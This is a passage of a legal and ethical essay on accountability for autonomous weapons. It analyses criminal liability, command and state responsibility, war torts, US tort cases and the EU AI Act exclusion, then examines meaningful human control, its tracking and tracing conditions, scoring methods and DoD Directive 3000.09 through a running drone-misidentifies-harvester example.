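The person prosecutors can most easily reach may have had little control. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which investigators and the public kept blaming pilots even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. Operators of autonomous weapons are in a similar position because they are the last people to touch the weapon.

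### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that she knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about it, and that she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it or report it to the authorities. The crime must also have resulted from her failure to control her forces properly. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30's, which makes this route attractive to anyone who wants to hold commanders liable for autonomous weapons.

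Command responsibility doesn't work for the weapon's own mistakes. The blog Rethinking SLIC points out that the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a machine may be unable to commit one because it has no guilty mind. The duties in Article 28 of the Rome Statute also make little sense for a drone, since a commander can ground it or send it back to the engineers but can't put it on trial. Alessandra Spadaro made the point in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

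*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mainly about cyber weapons, shows how little support there is for the argument some people make that a commander who knows what a weapon can do "should have known" what it would do. The statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal used the phrase "had reason to know". In the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, trial judges read this as "should have known", but the appeal judges reversed them. The appeal judges rejected negligence as a basis for liability and required that information actually available to the superior had put him on notice of offences.

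The ICC's wording is deliberately broader, so Blaškić's case doesn't settle the matter there. But Malik and colleagues observe that a machine may act so fast that nothing warns the commander before the harm occurs. Under their own test, she is responsible if she knew or ought to have known what kinds of things the system would do and didn't take reasonable steps against unlawful use. That would be a reasonable rule for a new treaty, but it is a strained reading of Article 28, which concerns the commander's knowledge of a crime by her forces.

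Article 28 does apply when people misuse the weapon. Suppose a drone crew repeatedly attacks markets on purpose, and complaints with video reach headquarters. A commander who leaves the complaints unopened can be liable even if she never learned of the attacks, because she should have known. The article may also apply if she learns of a deliberate attack only afterwards and never reports it.

If the drone attacks three harvesters by mistake and the commander sends it back over the same fields, she has not failed to prevent a crime by a subordinate. The prosecutor has to treat the next launch as her own act and prove a more demanding mental element than if she had ignored crimes by her crew, which makes it harder for the ICC to convict her.

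### Do machines make the gap any wider?

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, examined whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot itself could be held liable if a robot broke the law. It concluded that under existing law most of the people involved would escape liability, and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

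The British government, by contrast, has told the UN that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to regulate these weapons. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence placed legal responsibility for any military activity with the last person to issue the command authorising it. The ministry assumed that officials had shown the system's basic workings to be lawful before releasing it for service.

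Human Rights Watch has the stronger case on criminal liability. The British rule is valuable because it names someone who must answer for a strike, but it doesn't establish the intent required for a criminal conviction. If the colonel who authorised the launch reasonably believed that the valley contained only guns, he may have to explain his decision, but no court can convict him of a war crime.

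Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argued in passages that Bo quotes that autonomy isn't to blame. A soldier who attacks a vehicle that he mistakes for an enemy tank commits no crime. Nor does one who fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians, if he had no reason to suspect it would malfunction. Heller held that the accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers. He expected it to be smaller, because better target recognition would mean fewer mistakes.

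Bo agrees that the gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She blames it partly on a legal framework aimed at intended harm and partly on a lack of political will to deal with any other kind. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility disappears in an ordinary air strike. The analyst who estimates civilian casualties may feel the commander pushed for a low number, while the commander can believe the decision relied on good information. Everyone can then attribute the deaths to faulty intelligence. Bo thinks AI adds more layers to this process and more opportunities for mistakes.

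She also objects that nobody can cleanly compare human and machine errors. Armies lack good statistics on human targeting mistakes, and many mistakes involve both people and software. For example, people label the training data, the software proposes a target, and a tired officer approves it.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that psychologists have studied human error extensively and that the comparison is an empirical matter. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers, and he would require the state that wants to use it to show this. But his reply concerns compliance and leaves Bo's argument about accountability largely unanswered.

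Heller is right that criminal law already excuses most honest mistakes. But his comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a lower error rate can still come with more deaths. For example, crews that hit the wrong target once in 100 strikes would make about five mistakes in 500 strikes, while drones that err once in 400 strikes would make about 20 in 8,000.

The evidence also changes when the drone picks the target. Investigators can ask a soldier who destroyed a farm vehicle what he saw, and may catch a lie by comparing his account with the light, the distance and his radio messages. With the drone, nobody held any belief about that particular vehicle, so there is no honest mistake about it to test. The people involved had beliefs about the drone and the valley, usually formed hours or years earlier. If nobody recorded those beliefs, investigators lose the check that a soldier's testimony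 would have given them.

### What the state owes

A claim against the state avoids most problems of proving guilt. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as customary law, make a state responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

Attribution is easy when an army uses the weapon, because armed forces are an organ of the state and Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. As Malik and colleagues point out, it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out the action. Writers on autonomous weapons often turn instead to Article 8, which covers private groups acting under a state's direction or control and is much harder to satisfy. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that even financing, organising and equipping a rebel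 force and selecting its targets was not enough to attribute the force's conduct to the state. That test would matter if a government gave drones to a militia.

*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) also argues that the state always remains responsible, because a commander has to authorise the weapon's use in accordance with humanitarian law. It makes an exception for hypothetical weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, which it suggests treating as agents of the state, much like state organs. A drone that matches images to a target profile would not need to be treated this way.

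The articles contain no general requirement that any individual be at fault. A breach may consist of several small failures by different people. In the harvester case, neither the data team nor the intelligence officer is a criminal, but a tribunal could find that the army as a whole failed to take feasible precautions because it never combined what they knew.

A state that commits a breach owes full reparation, which can include compensation and a formal acknowledgement of the wrong. If the drone killed the driver through a lawful mistake, there is no breach and the state owes nothing. A claim against the state therefore still depends partly on what people knew, even though it doesn't require proving anyone guilty.

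Finding a court that can hear a case is often harder than proving it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so the driver's family would have to persuade its own government to bring a claim. National courts usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for violations during Uganda's military intervention there, more than 22 years after Congo filed the case.

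The state that launched the weapon also holds most of the evidence. Malik and colleagues note that a state could collect everything needed to establish its legal responsibility and show none of it to its own legislature or public. They propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising the deployment of an autonomous cyber weapon. They examined such bodies in the United States, Britain, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive the notification today. The laws that let these bodies see secret material often exclude particular ongoing operations.

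### War torts

Crootof proposes to address the gap in criminal liability by relying less on criminal law. In 2016 she observed that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, and a single act, such as a punch, can be both a tort and a crime. Crootof proposed "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law for which the state would be liable even if no individual was guilty of a crime.

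In a second article in 2022, also called *War Torts*, she proposed that states pay for lawful acts of war that harm civilians too. The army would then owe the harvester driver's family compensation even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, whereas under the 2016 proposal they have a claim only if the army broke the law. The 2022 proposal seems fairer to people who never agreed to bear the weapon's risks.

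Human Rights Watch objected in 2015 that no-fault compensation can help victims but doesn't hold anyone accountable. A rich army might come to treat the payments as a running cost. Crootof's scheme would still allow prosecutions, but it could make governments less eager to bring them once they have paid.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a case brought after a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, judges on the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit gave reasons for keeping tort law out of war altogether. They thought the threat of liability would make soldiers too cautious in combat. They also considered it senseless to compensate a few victims of negligence when so many others suffer intentional harm in war, and they doubted that Americans would want to punish their own service members for actions taken to save their own lives.

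These reasons apply less well to autonomous weapons. The officials who approve a drone and the engineers who choose its training data aren't in the middle of combat, and more caution from them would be welcome. Crootof's later version also addresses the complaint about singling out a few victims, because it doesn't limit compensation to the victims of negligence. The more serious obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay for harm they can now lawfully cause without paying, and no group of states has done so.

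### Suing the army or the manufacturer

The driver's family might try to sue in the country where the weapon was made. In the United States, the best-documented example, courts have put up considerable barriers to such suits.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. In *Koohi*, relatives of some of the dead sued the government over the crew's mistake. The Ninth Circuit held that the exclusion applied even though Congress had not declared war, and whether or not the military had been careful. The judges added that it didn't matter whether the missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". A claim over an autonomous weapon used in combat seems unlikely to survive that reasoning.

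The relatives also sued the companies behind Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, claiming that design defects had contributed to the mistake. Private companies have no sovereign immunity, but the judges held that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people targeted by authorised military force. They reasoned that making the manufacturers liable would create the duty that the exclusion was meant to rule out, so federal law displaced the claims.

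Manufacturers have another defence, from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Court held that a contractor escapes liability for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- The United States approved precise specifications for the equipment.
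- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the United States about the dangers they involved.

Suppose a US contractor built the drone that mistook a harvester for a self-propelled gun. If the army required only that the drone find a certain share of self-propelled guns, and the company's engineers chose the training pictures, the specifications did not address farm machinery. The Court gave a similar example in *Boyle*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature. But if army officials approved the training data and the match threshold after the company had warned them about harvesters, the government contractor defence would probably succeed. It would fail if the company knew the drone could confuse the two and did not tell the army.

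The warning condition also gives the company a strong reason to tell the army about the weapon's faults in writing. Officials who go ahead after such a warning can't claim that they didn't know about the faults.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) moved the law somewhat in favour of claimants. A Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor at a US base in Afghanistan built a suicide vest there and injured a soldier, Winston Hencely. Army investigators blamed the main contractor, Fluor, for failing to supervise him. A lower court had barred Hencely's suit because it arose from combatant activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what it is being sued for. The Court rejected a blanket bar on suits from war zones and said that a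 claim conflicts with federal interests only if the contractor's conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own decision.

The majority didn't discuss *Koohi*, so lower courts will have to work out how much of it survives. Hencely was an American soldier suing over a contractor's breach of its instructions, whereas the families in *Koohi* had lost people to American fire. A manufacturer will say that nobody owed the harvester driver a duty of care and that the army chose to launch the drone. The driver's family can answer that the software, not a soldier, selected the harvester, because of a flaw that the army never ordered and might not have known about. This argument is stronger than it would be for a conventional missile, but the outcome is uncertain.

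Even a family that gets past these defences faces a difficult trial. Justice Alito warned in his *Hencely* dissent that such suits could require the military to disclose sensitive documents, which the government might resist by invoking state secrets. He also warned that a court might have to apply the law of the country where the injury happened. Both problems are likely in a suit by the family of a farmer killed abroad.

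The European Union's AI Act offers claimants little help, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that public or private organisations place on the market, put into service or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A drone built only to hunt artillery is therefore exempt from the Act's record-keeping and human oversight requirements for high-risk systems. If a company also sold the recognition software to farmers, the Act could apply to that civilian use. The exclusion doesn't itself prevent anyone from suing the manufacturer under national law, but claimants can't point to a breach of the Act, and the Act doesn't guarantee that any logs exist.

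### The routes compared

| Route | Defendant | Required proof | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime at the ICC | Operator or commander, and very rarely a designer | They intentionally directed an attack against civilians, or knew it would cause clearly excessive harm. | Awareness of a risk is not enough. |
| Wilful attack under Additional Protocol I, in a national court | Operator or commander | They wilfully attacked civilians and caused death or serious injury. Recklessness may be enough. | The prosecutor must show that they knew of the danger. |
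| Command responsibility | Commander | Her forces committed a crime that she knew or should have known about, and she failed to act. | A weapon's error is not a crime by a subordinate. |
| State responsibility | The state whose forces used the weapon | Its forces breached international law. | A lawful mistake is not a breach, and often no court has jurisdiction. |
| War torts (proposed) | The state whose forces used the weapon | They seriously violated humanitarian law or, in the later version, harmed civilians even lawfully. | States have not agreed to pay. |
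| Negligence suit in the United States | US government | Its personnel negligently caused the death. | The law excludes claims arising from combatant activities. |
| Product liability suit in the United States | Manufacturer | A defect in the weapon caused the death. | The manufacturer can rely on *Boyle* and, less securely since *Hencely*, on *Koohi*. |
| Enforcement of the EU AI Act | Manufacturer or user | They breached a duty under the Act. | The Act excludes exclusively military systems. |

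## Linking an engagement to a person who understood it

Most of the legal routes depend on proving, after a strike, what particular people knew. Before a launch, an army can also check that somebody understands the weapon well enough to answer for what it may do. That check is a large part of meaningful human control, the standard that people, not machines, must govern the use of force closely enough to answer for it.

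Campaigners and diplomats adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn it into requirements that engineers and officials could design for. They first argue that control takes more than having a person in the loop, because that person's whole job may be to press a button when a light comes on. It also takes more than a deliberate human act that causes the attack, because the person who acts may not know what the weapon can do.

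### Guidance control

Their account builds on a theory that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998 to explain when people are responsible for everyday actions. On this theory, a person can be responsible for an action even if it has ordinary causes, such as their genes and upbringing. What matters is the process that led to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call its mechanism. A person has guidance control over an action if its mechanism meets two conditions:

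- It is moderately responsive to reasons. When there are strong reasons to act differently, it can recognise them and lead the person to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
- It is the person's own, because they have taken responsibility for it.

An agoraphobic man who sees an injured stranger in the street may agree that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. The mechanism that keeps him indoors doesn't respond to that reason, so he lacks guidance control over staying there. The ownership condition covers cases such as brainwashing, where the behaviour does respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. To take responsibility for a mechanism, a person must believe, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may therefore react to them morally. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame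 the coin, because they know what they are relying on.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond one person's mind. When a commander attacks with a drone, the mechanism includes the drone, its software and the crew as well as her own deliberation. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition. This explains how she can leave the choice of target to software and remain responsible, but it makes ownership much harder to establish. People usually have some idea of how they make up their own minds, but a commander who didn't build the drone, and may never have met anyone who did, may not know how it selects targets.

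### The tracking condition

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", no matter how many layers of software and equipment separate people from the final effect. It must respond both to the facts around it and to what the people behind it have reason to do about those facts.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false, so the test covers situations that never arose. Their example is an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, and so would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

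A drone could pass its trials in the same way. Suppose it was tested in a desert and attacked every self-propelled gun and ignored everything else. It may have learned to attack anything bulky with a long tube, a description that only the guns fit in a desert. If so, it passed without learning to distinguish guns from other objects of that shape, which is the distinction that matters to its commander.

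One wrong strike doesn't prove that tracking has failed, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic systems and say people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability. People can also meet that threshold by changing where the system operates. An automated car that can't cope with cyclists could remain under control if there were separate lanes, and an army could keep the drone away from farmland.

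The condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. They may be the reasons of operators, commanders, designers or legislators, and they may be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that both conditions are met when a commander uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. The attack is unlawful, and the commander is plainly to blame for it. Meaningful human control is therefore a test of whether somebody can be held responsible for a strike, even if the strike is a crime.

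### The tracing condition

The tracing condition requires that everything the system does can be traced back to at least one person who helped to design, program, operate or deploy it and who properly understands it, both technically and morally. That person must meet two requirements at the same time:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
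- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

Philosophers use "tracing" for cases in which responsibility goes back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, an operator who has no time to stop a drone may be responsible for launching it.

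How far back responsibility can be traced depends on what people could check. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's aviation example, a pilot ought to establish before take-off whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty in an emergency. He can't inspect everything himself, so he has to rely on engineers and mechanics. If he relied on them reasonably and they let him down, responsibility for the accident may trace back to them. The designers must not make his check impossible or unduly difficult.

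Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, whereas Peter Asaro thinks such approval is always necessary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also disagree with Roorda, who argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough. A procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon even if she has not had the training to do so.

The tracing condition differs from traceability, which is the practical ability to reconstruct what happened. Investigators may use a complete log to identify a commander who understood nothing about the drone. They may also find no evidence that a commander understood it, even if she understood it well.

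### Questions about a named person

An assessor can break the tracing condition into questions, starting with who the person is. The answer must name an individual, because only the people in a procurement office, not the office itself, can understand its file on the drone. That person must also have helped design or use the version that flew the mission, since an engineer who knew last year's software well may know little about its replacement.

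Next, the assessor should find out what that person knew. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat his list:

- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area
- its ability to comply with humanitarian law in that particular place
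- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
- whether the general's staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

A commander needs to know what the drone mistakes for a gun and in what conditions this has been tested, not only that the drone is "99 per cent accurate". To check her understanding, an assessor could show her pictures from the trials, ask which objects she expects the drone to attack, and compare her answers with the trial results.

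The phrase "in a position to understand" also covers people who didn't understand. A commander who had the trial report in her inbox and never opened it was in a position to understand the drone's faults. That may be enough to blame her, but she could not have saved the driver by using knowledge she didn't have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing involves more than finding someone to blame, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. An assessor should therefore insist on actual understanding before a launch. The weaker wording is more appropriate in an investigation, where someone's failure to read a report may be the point at issue.

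It is harder to establish whether the commander grasped the moral stakes and accepted her role. She has to see that if the drone kills a farmer, his family may fairly demand an explanation from her. A signed form is weak evidence that she understood this. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that organisations tend to translate principles into audit trails and checklists that may "merely demonstrate control on paper". Her actions are better evidence, for example if she asked whether anyone was farming in the valley, shortened a search or refused a launch.

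Finally, the assessor should ask whether the person could have acted on what they knew. An engineer who discovers the harvester problem after leaving the company understands it fully but has no power to fix it. A junior analyst whose warnings nobody has to read is in the same position. The two requirements of the tracing condition don't mention this power explicitly, but the account would make little sense without it, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began by objecting to arrangements in which a person is present but has no real options.

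### Half an understanding

People often meet one condition and not the other. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) found this when it applied both conditions to three crashes in the United States. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In 2018 a Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and another Tesla ran into a parked police car in California.

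Calvert and colleagues think the drivers could grasp the moral side, since anyone behind the wheel should realise that inattention may hurt someone and that others may hold them responsible. But they think the drivers failed the technical requirement, which includes practical ability as well as knowledge. Many studies have found that people who only monitor a machine lose track of what is going on and react slowly, so the drivers probably misjudged their ability to step in. The Uber car's software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that the car had to brake. However, emergency braking was switched off, and the system wasn't designed to alert the driver, who was distracted.

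The designers, by contrast, knew the limits of their systems, since the manufacturers told drivers to stay attentive at all times. But the companies used these disclaimers to shield themselves from liability, and Calvert and colleagues concluded that the designers had only a limited recognition of their own moral responsibility. The evidence for this is thin. A disclaimer shows how a company wants to allocate liability, but individual engineers may feel quite differently about their work, and finding out would require asking them.

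The harvester case could follow the same pattern. The test engineer knew that the drone confused harvesters with guns, but she thought of her report as paperwork and assumed that commanders would answer for how they used the weapon. The commander expected to answer for the strike but believed that the drone could recognise a harvester. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost exactly this division between programmers and commanders, and say it arguably leaves a responsibility gap because nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

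That conclusion goes too far if it means that nobody is to blame. The engineer hid a danger she had seen, and her failure to think of herself as responsible doesn't excuse her and may even make her more blameworthy. The tracing condition is better understood as a test of control than of blame. A weapon that fails it was not under proper control, and someone may well be at fault for that.

### Scores and checklists

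Calvert and colleagues also devised a way of scoring how well a system meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, explain how it works. Assessors rate four aspects on a six-point scale that runs up to 5:

1. whether someone or something exerts operational control
2. whether a person is involved
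3. how well that person can understand and use the system
4. how well they understand their moral responsibility for it

For each aspect, assessors rate every candidate and keep the highest rating. They then work down the list, carrying forward the lower of the current aspect's rating and the score so far, so a low rating early on limits every later score. In a trial of the method on a car that could drive itself or be driven by a person, the first two aspects scored 5 and 4, but technical understanding and moral understanding each scored 2, so the final score was 2 out of 5.

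Taking the lowest score is sensible, because good brakes don't make up for a driver who doesn't know how to use them. But the method picks the best person separately for each aspect, so it can miss the very problem that the tracing condition is meant to catch. Suppose the first two aspects score 5 in the harvester case, and assessors rate the engineer and the commander like this:

| | Understands the drone | Understands her own responsibility | Lower of the two |
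|---|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Commander | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest rating | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The method as described would keep the two fives and give the drone a perfect score, although nobody had both kinds of understanding. Taking each person's lower rating first, and then the highest of those ratings, fixes this and gives a score of 1.

The ratings are also subjective, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that they applied their framework mostly in desk research and simulations. They regard control as a matter of degree. Suryana goes further in the Delft thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

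Other researchers have preferred a checklist. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that designers can work towards:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the machine stays within it. A hammer can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be, and a drone may be able to search farmland in harvest week when its users ought not to send it there.
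- The people and the AI agents have appropriate and mutually compatible representations. A crew that thinks in terms of guns, tractors and harvesters is badly matched with software that has only the categories "gun" and "not gun".
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the machine does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

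For weapons, the most useful of these properties is the requirement that responsibility match ability and authority. An operator with four seconds to recognise a harvester can't fairly carry most of the responsibility for hitting it, even if his job description assigns it to him. But the properties came out of brainstorming among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, who illustrated them with two invented scenarios, an automated car and software that scores job applicants from video interviews. The group did not test whether systems with these properties are easier to control.

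Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum designed an oversight framework specifically for autonomous weapons. It combines technical controls, controls on how people and machines work together, and governance by outside institutions. It includes bodies that can make people explain themselves, which is an advantage over a score for understanding because a commander may understand her drone perfectly and still have nobody to answer to.

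Verdiesen and Dignum asked panels from the armed forces, foreign policy, industry and non-governmental organisations which values should govern the use of autonomous weapons. The panels most consistently chose human oversight, predictability and accountability. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) cites this result to support its scoring method, but notes that the result doesn't show how much weight each value deserves.

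Nayak and colleagues give a cyber weapon scores between 0 and 1 for how well the state that deploys it can understand it, predict it, override it, intervene in time and audit it afterwards. Override has the largest weight, 0.30. All eleven documented operations they scored fell below their threshold, which is 0.875 for a target that is 85 per cent likely to be civilian. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, scored 0.44. They describe the weights and thresholds as illustrative, so the exact numbers mean little.

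A weighted average is also a poor way to judge control. They calculate that a weapon with perfect marks for everything else and only 0.60 for override would score 0.88 and pass, so they say assessors must also check each mark separately. More importantly, the marks belong to a state, and no part of the score depends on whether any one person understood the weapon and expected to answer for it. A high total would therefore not show that the tracing condition was met.

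### How many people need to understand?

The tracing condition is easy to meet if taken literally. One engineer at the factory could satisfy it for every drone the company sells, even if none of the crews that launch them understood what they were doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly avoid this problem because they present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions and don't claim that one informed person is always enough. Santoni de Sio and colleagues ask for "at least one, ideally more". The question about power to act also helps, because the factory engineer can't call off a launch. An assessor should therefore look for somebody in the mission's chain of command as well as somebody in the design team.

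An army might designate one officer per unit as the person who understands the drone. This is a good arrangement if she has the training and can stop a launch, but otherwise the army has only chosen in advance whom to blame. Longo calls this position the "moral crumple zone" because blame lands on the operator nearest to a system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

A more serious objection is that the condition is too strict, because modern weapons are too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole. No captain understands every system on her ship, and navies still hold captains responsible for their ships. As the example of the pilot suggests, a commander can rely on engineers for most of the technical detail if she knows what they tested, why she should trust them and what they told her to avoid. She can leave it to them to know how the drone's software represents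 a gun, but she needs to know that it may represent a harvester in the same way. She can't delegate that knowledge to someone with no say in where the drone goes.

Somebody has to take what the engineers know to the people who plan missions, and organisations are bad at making sure this happens. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a focus group of eleven Dutch driving examiners, who complained that no one is responsible, or feels responsible, for ensuring that drivers understand what driver-assistance systems do.

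### Understanding an opaque system

Even a well-informed engineer may not be able to say why a neural network identified a harvester as a gun. Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in practice if people lack the time or skill they would need to understand it. For example, a developer may retrain a model every few weeks, so that each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, perhaps because its internal layers correspond to nothing people can identify. They think nearly all systems trained on large amounts of data are opaque in both ways.

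Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires an understanding of what the system can do and what effects it may have. If it required knowing how each input leads to an output, no weapon of this kind could satisfy it. A dog handler can know that his dog attacks people who run, even if he knows nothing about its brain. Engineers can learn about a drone in a similar way, by testing it in many situations, and explanation software may add something, but they discover only the confusions they think to look for.

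Wood and Rebera argue that people with good character and trained judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they have a minimum knowledge of how the systems work. Judgement matters because a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason to spare him. They also treat judgement as a finite resource, which suggests that armies should not use it up on hundreds of routine approvals.

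This argument is persuasive about the moral requirement but less so about the technical one. Experience improves people's intuitions when they find out whether they were right, but a commander whose drones fly beyond radio range may rarely learn what they hit. A board of inquiry will also struggle to examine a judgement that the commander can't put into words.

A better standard for opaque weapons is that someone should know the limits of the evidence about how they perform. A commander can't list every object that a drone might confuse with a gun, but she can know that nobody has tested it over wheat fields, which is a good reason not to send it there.

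### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that armed forces should replace the standard of meaningful human control altogether. According to the paper, the standard assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and it deprives armed forces of much of the benefit of autonomous systems. The paper also points out that the UN expert group has moved from that phrase to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

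Hepworth and colleagues draw their alternative from military doctrine, which distinguishes command from control. In Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and her job is to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower, covering authority over some of the activities of subordinate organisations as they carry out orders. Many Western armies also practise mission command, which dates back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander explains what she wants to achieve, why, and how much risk she will accept, and trusts her subordinates to work out how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues propose extending this relationship to machines and illustrate it with a fictional military operation.

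Their criticism applies to standards that require constant supervision, but largely not to that of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who accept that a person can be in control of a weapon from far away and long after her last order. Their positive proposal has a deeper problem, because mission command depends on subordinates who can understand what their commander wants and answer for what they do. A sergeant ordered to destroy the guns in a valley, who finds farmers harvesting wheat there, will realise that her commander didn't want them dead. She can radio for instructions, and a court martial can try her if she opens fire anyway. A drone can't recognise the problem or ask for instructions unless its designers foresaw the situation, and it can't be tried. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines.

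Replacing control with command would therefore make it clear who is responsible for a strike, but would not ensure that she understands the weapon. The tracing condition could still make use of the commander's statement of intent from mission command, which sets out the reasons the weapon is supposed to track. Suppose she writes that the drone should destroy the guns without harming anyone working in the fields. An assessor can then ask which setting, search area or launch time protects the people in the fields. If none of them does, the drone has no means of carrying out her order.

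## Setting duties for each role before the weapon is used

An army that wants someone to understand its drone has to choose that person before the launch and tell them what they must find out. No treaty sets out what designers, testers, generals and operators must each do with an autonomous weapon, so whoever assigns these duties has to draw them from national policies, the law on reviewing new weapons, and contracts with suppliers. The US policy, Directive 3000.09, is a good place to start because it covers the stages from design to launch.

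### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The directive binds the US armed forces and the officials who buy their weapons. It first requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. US officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that the right level differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack can't deliberate over each missile. But an assessor has little to check unless somebody wrote down what level they thought appropriate for this drone, and why.

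Other design requirements are easier to check. The weapon must complete engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Engineers must use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. In the harvester case, engineers could satisfy the rule on time and area with a twenty-minute timer and a boundary around the valley, but neither would have saved the driver, because he was inside the boundary.

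Testing comes next. The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and trials in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the army expects to fight over farmland, trials in a desert don't meet this standard, however many launches they include. If the system changes after the main operational trials, engineers must rerun tests on the altered software to confirm that its safety features still work, and must test any new way the system can operate. A data team that adds thousands of harvester pictures and retrains the drone therefore has to send the drone back to the testers, even if the team is confident that the drone is now safer.

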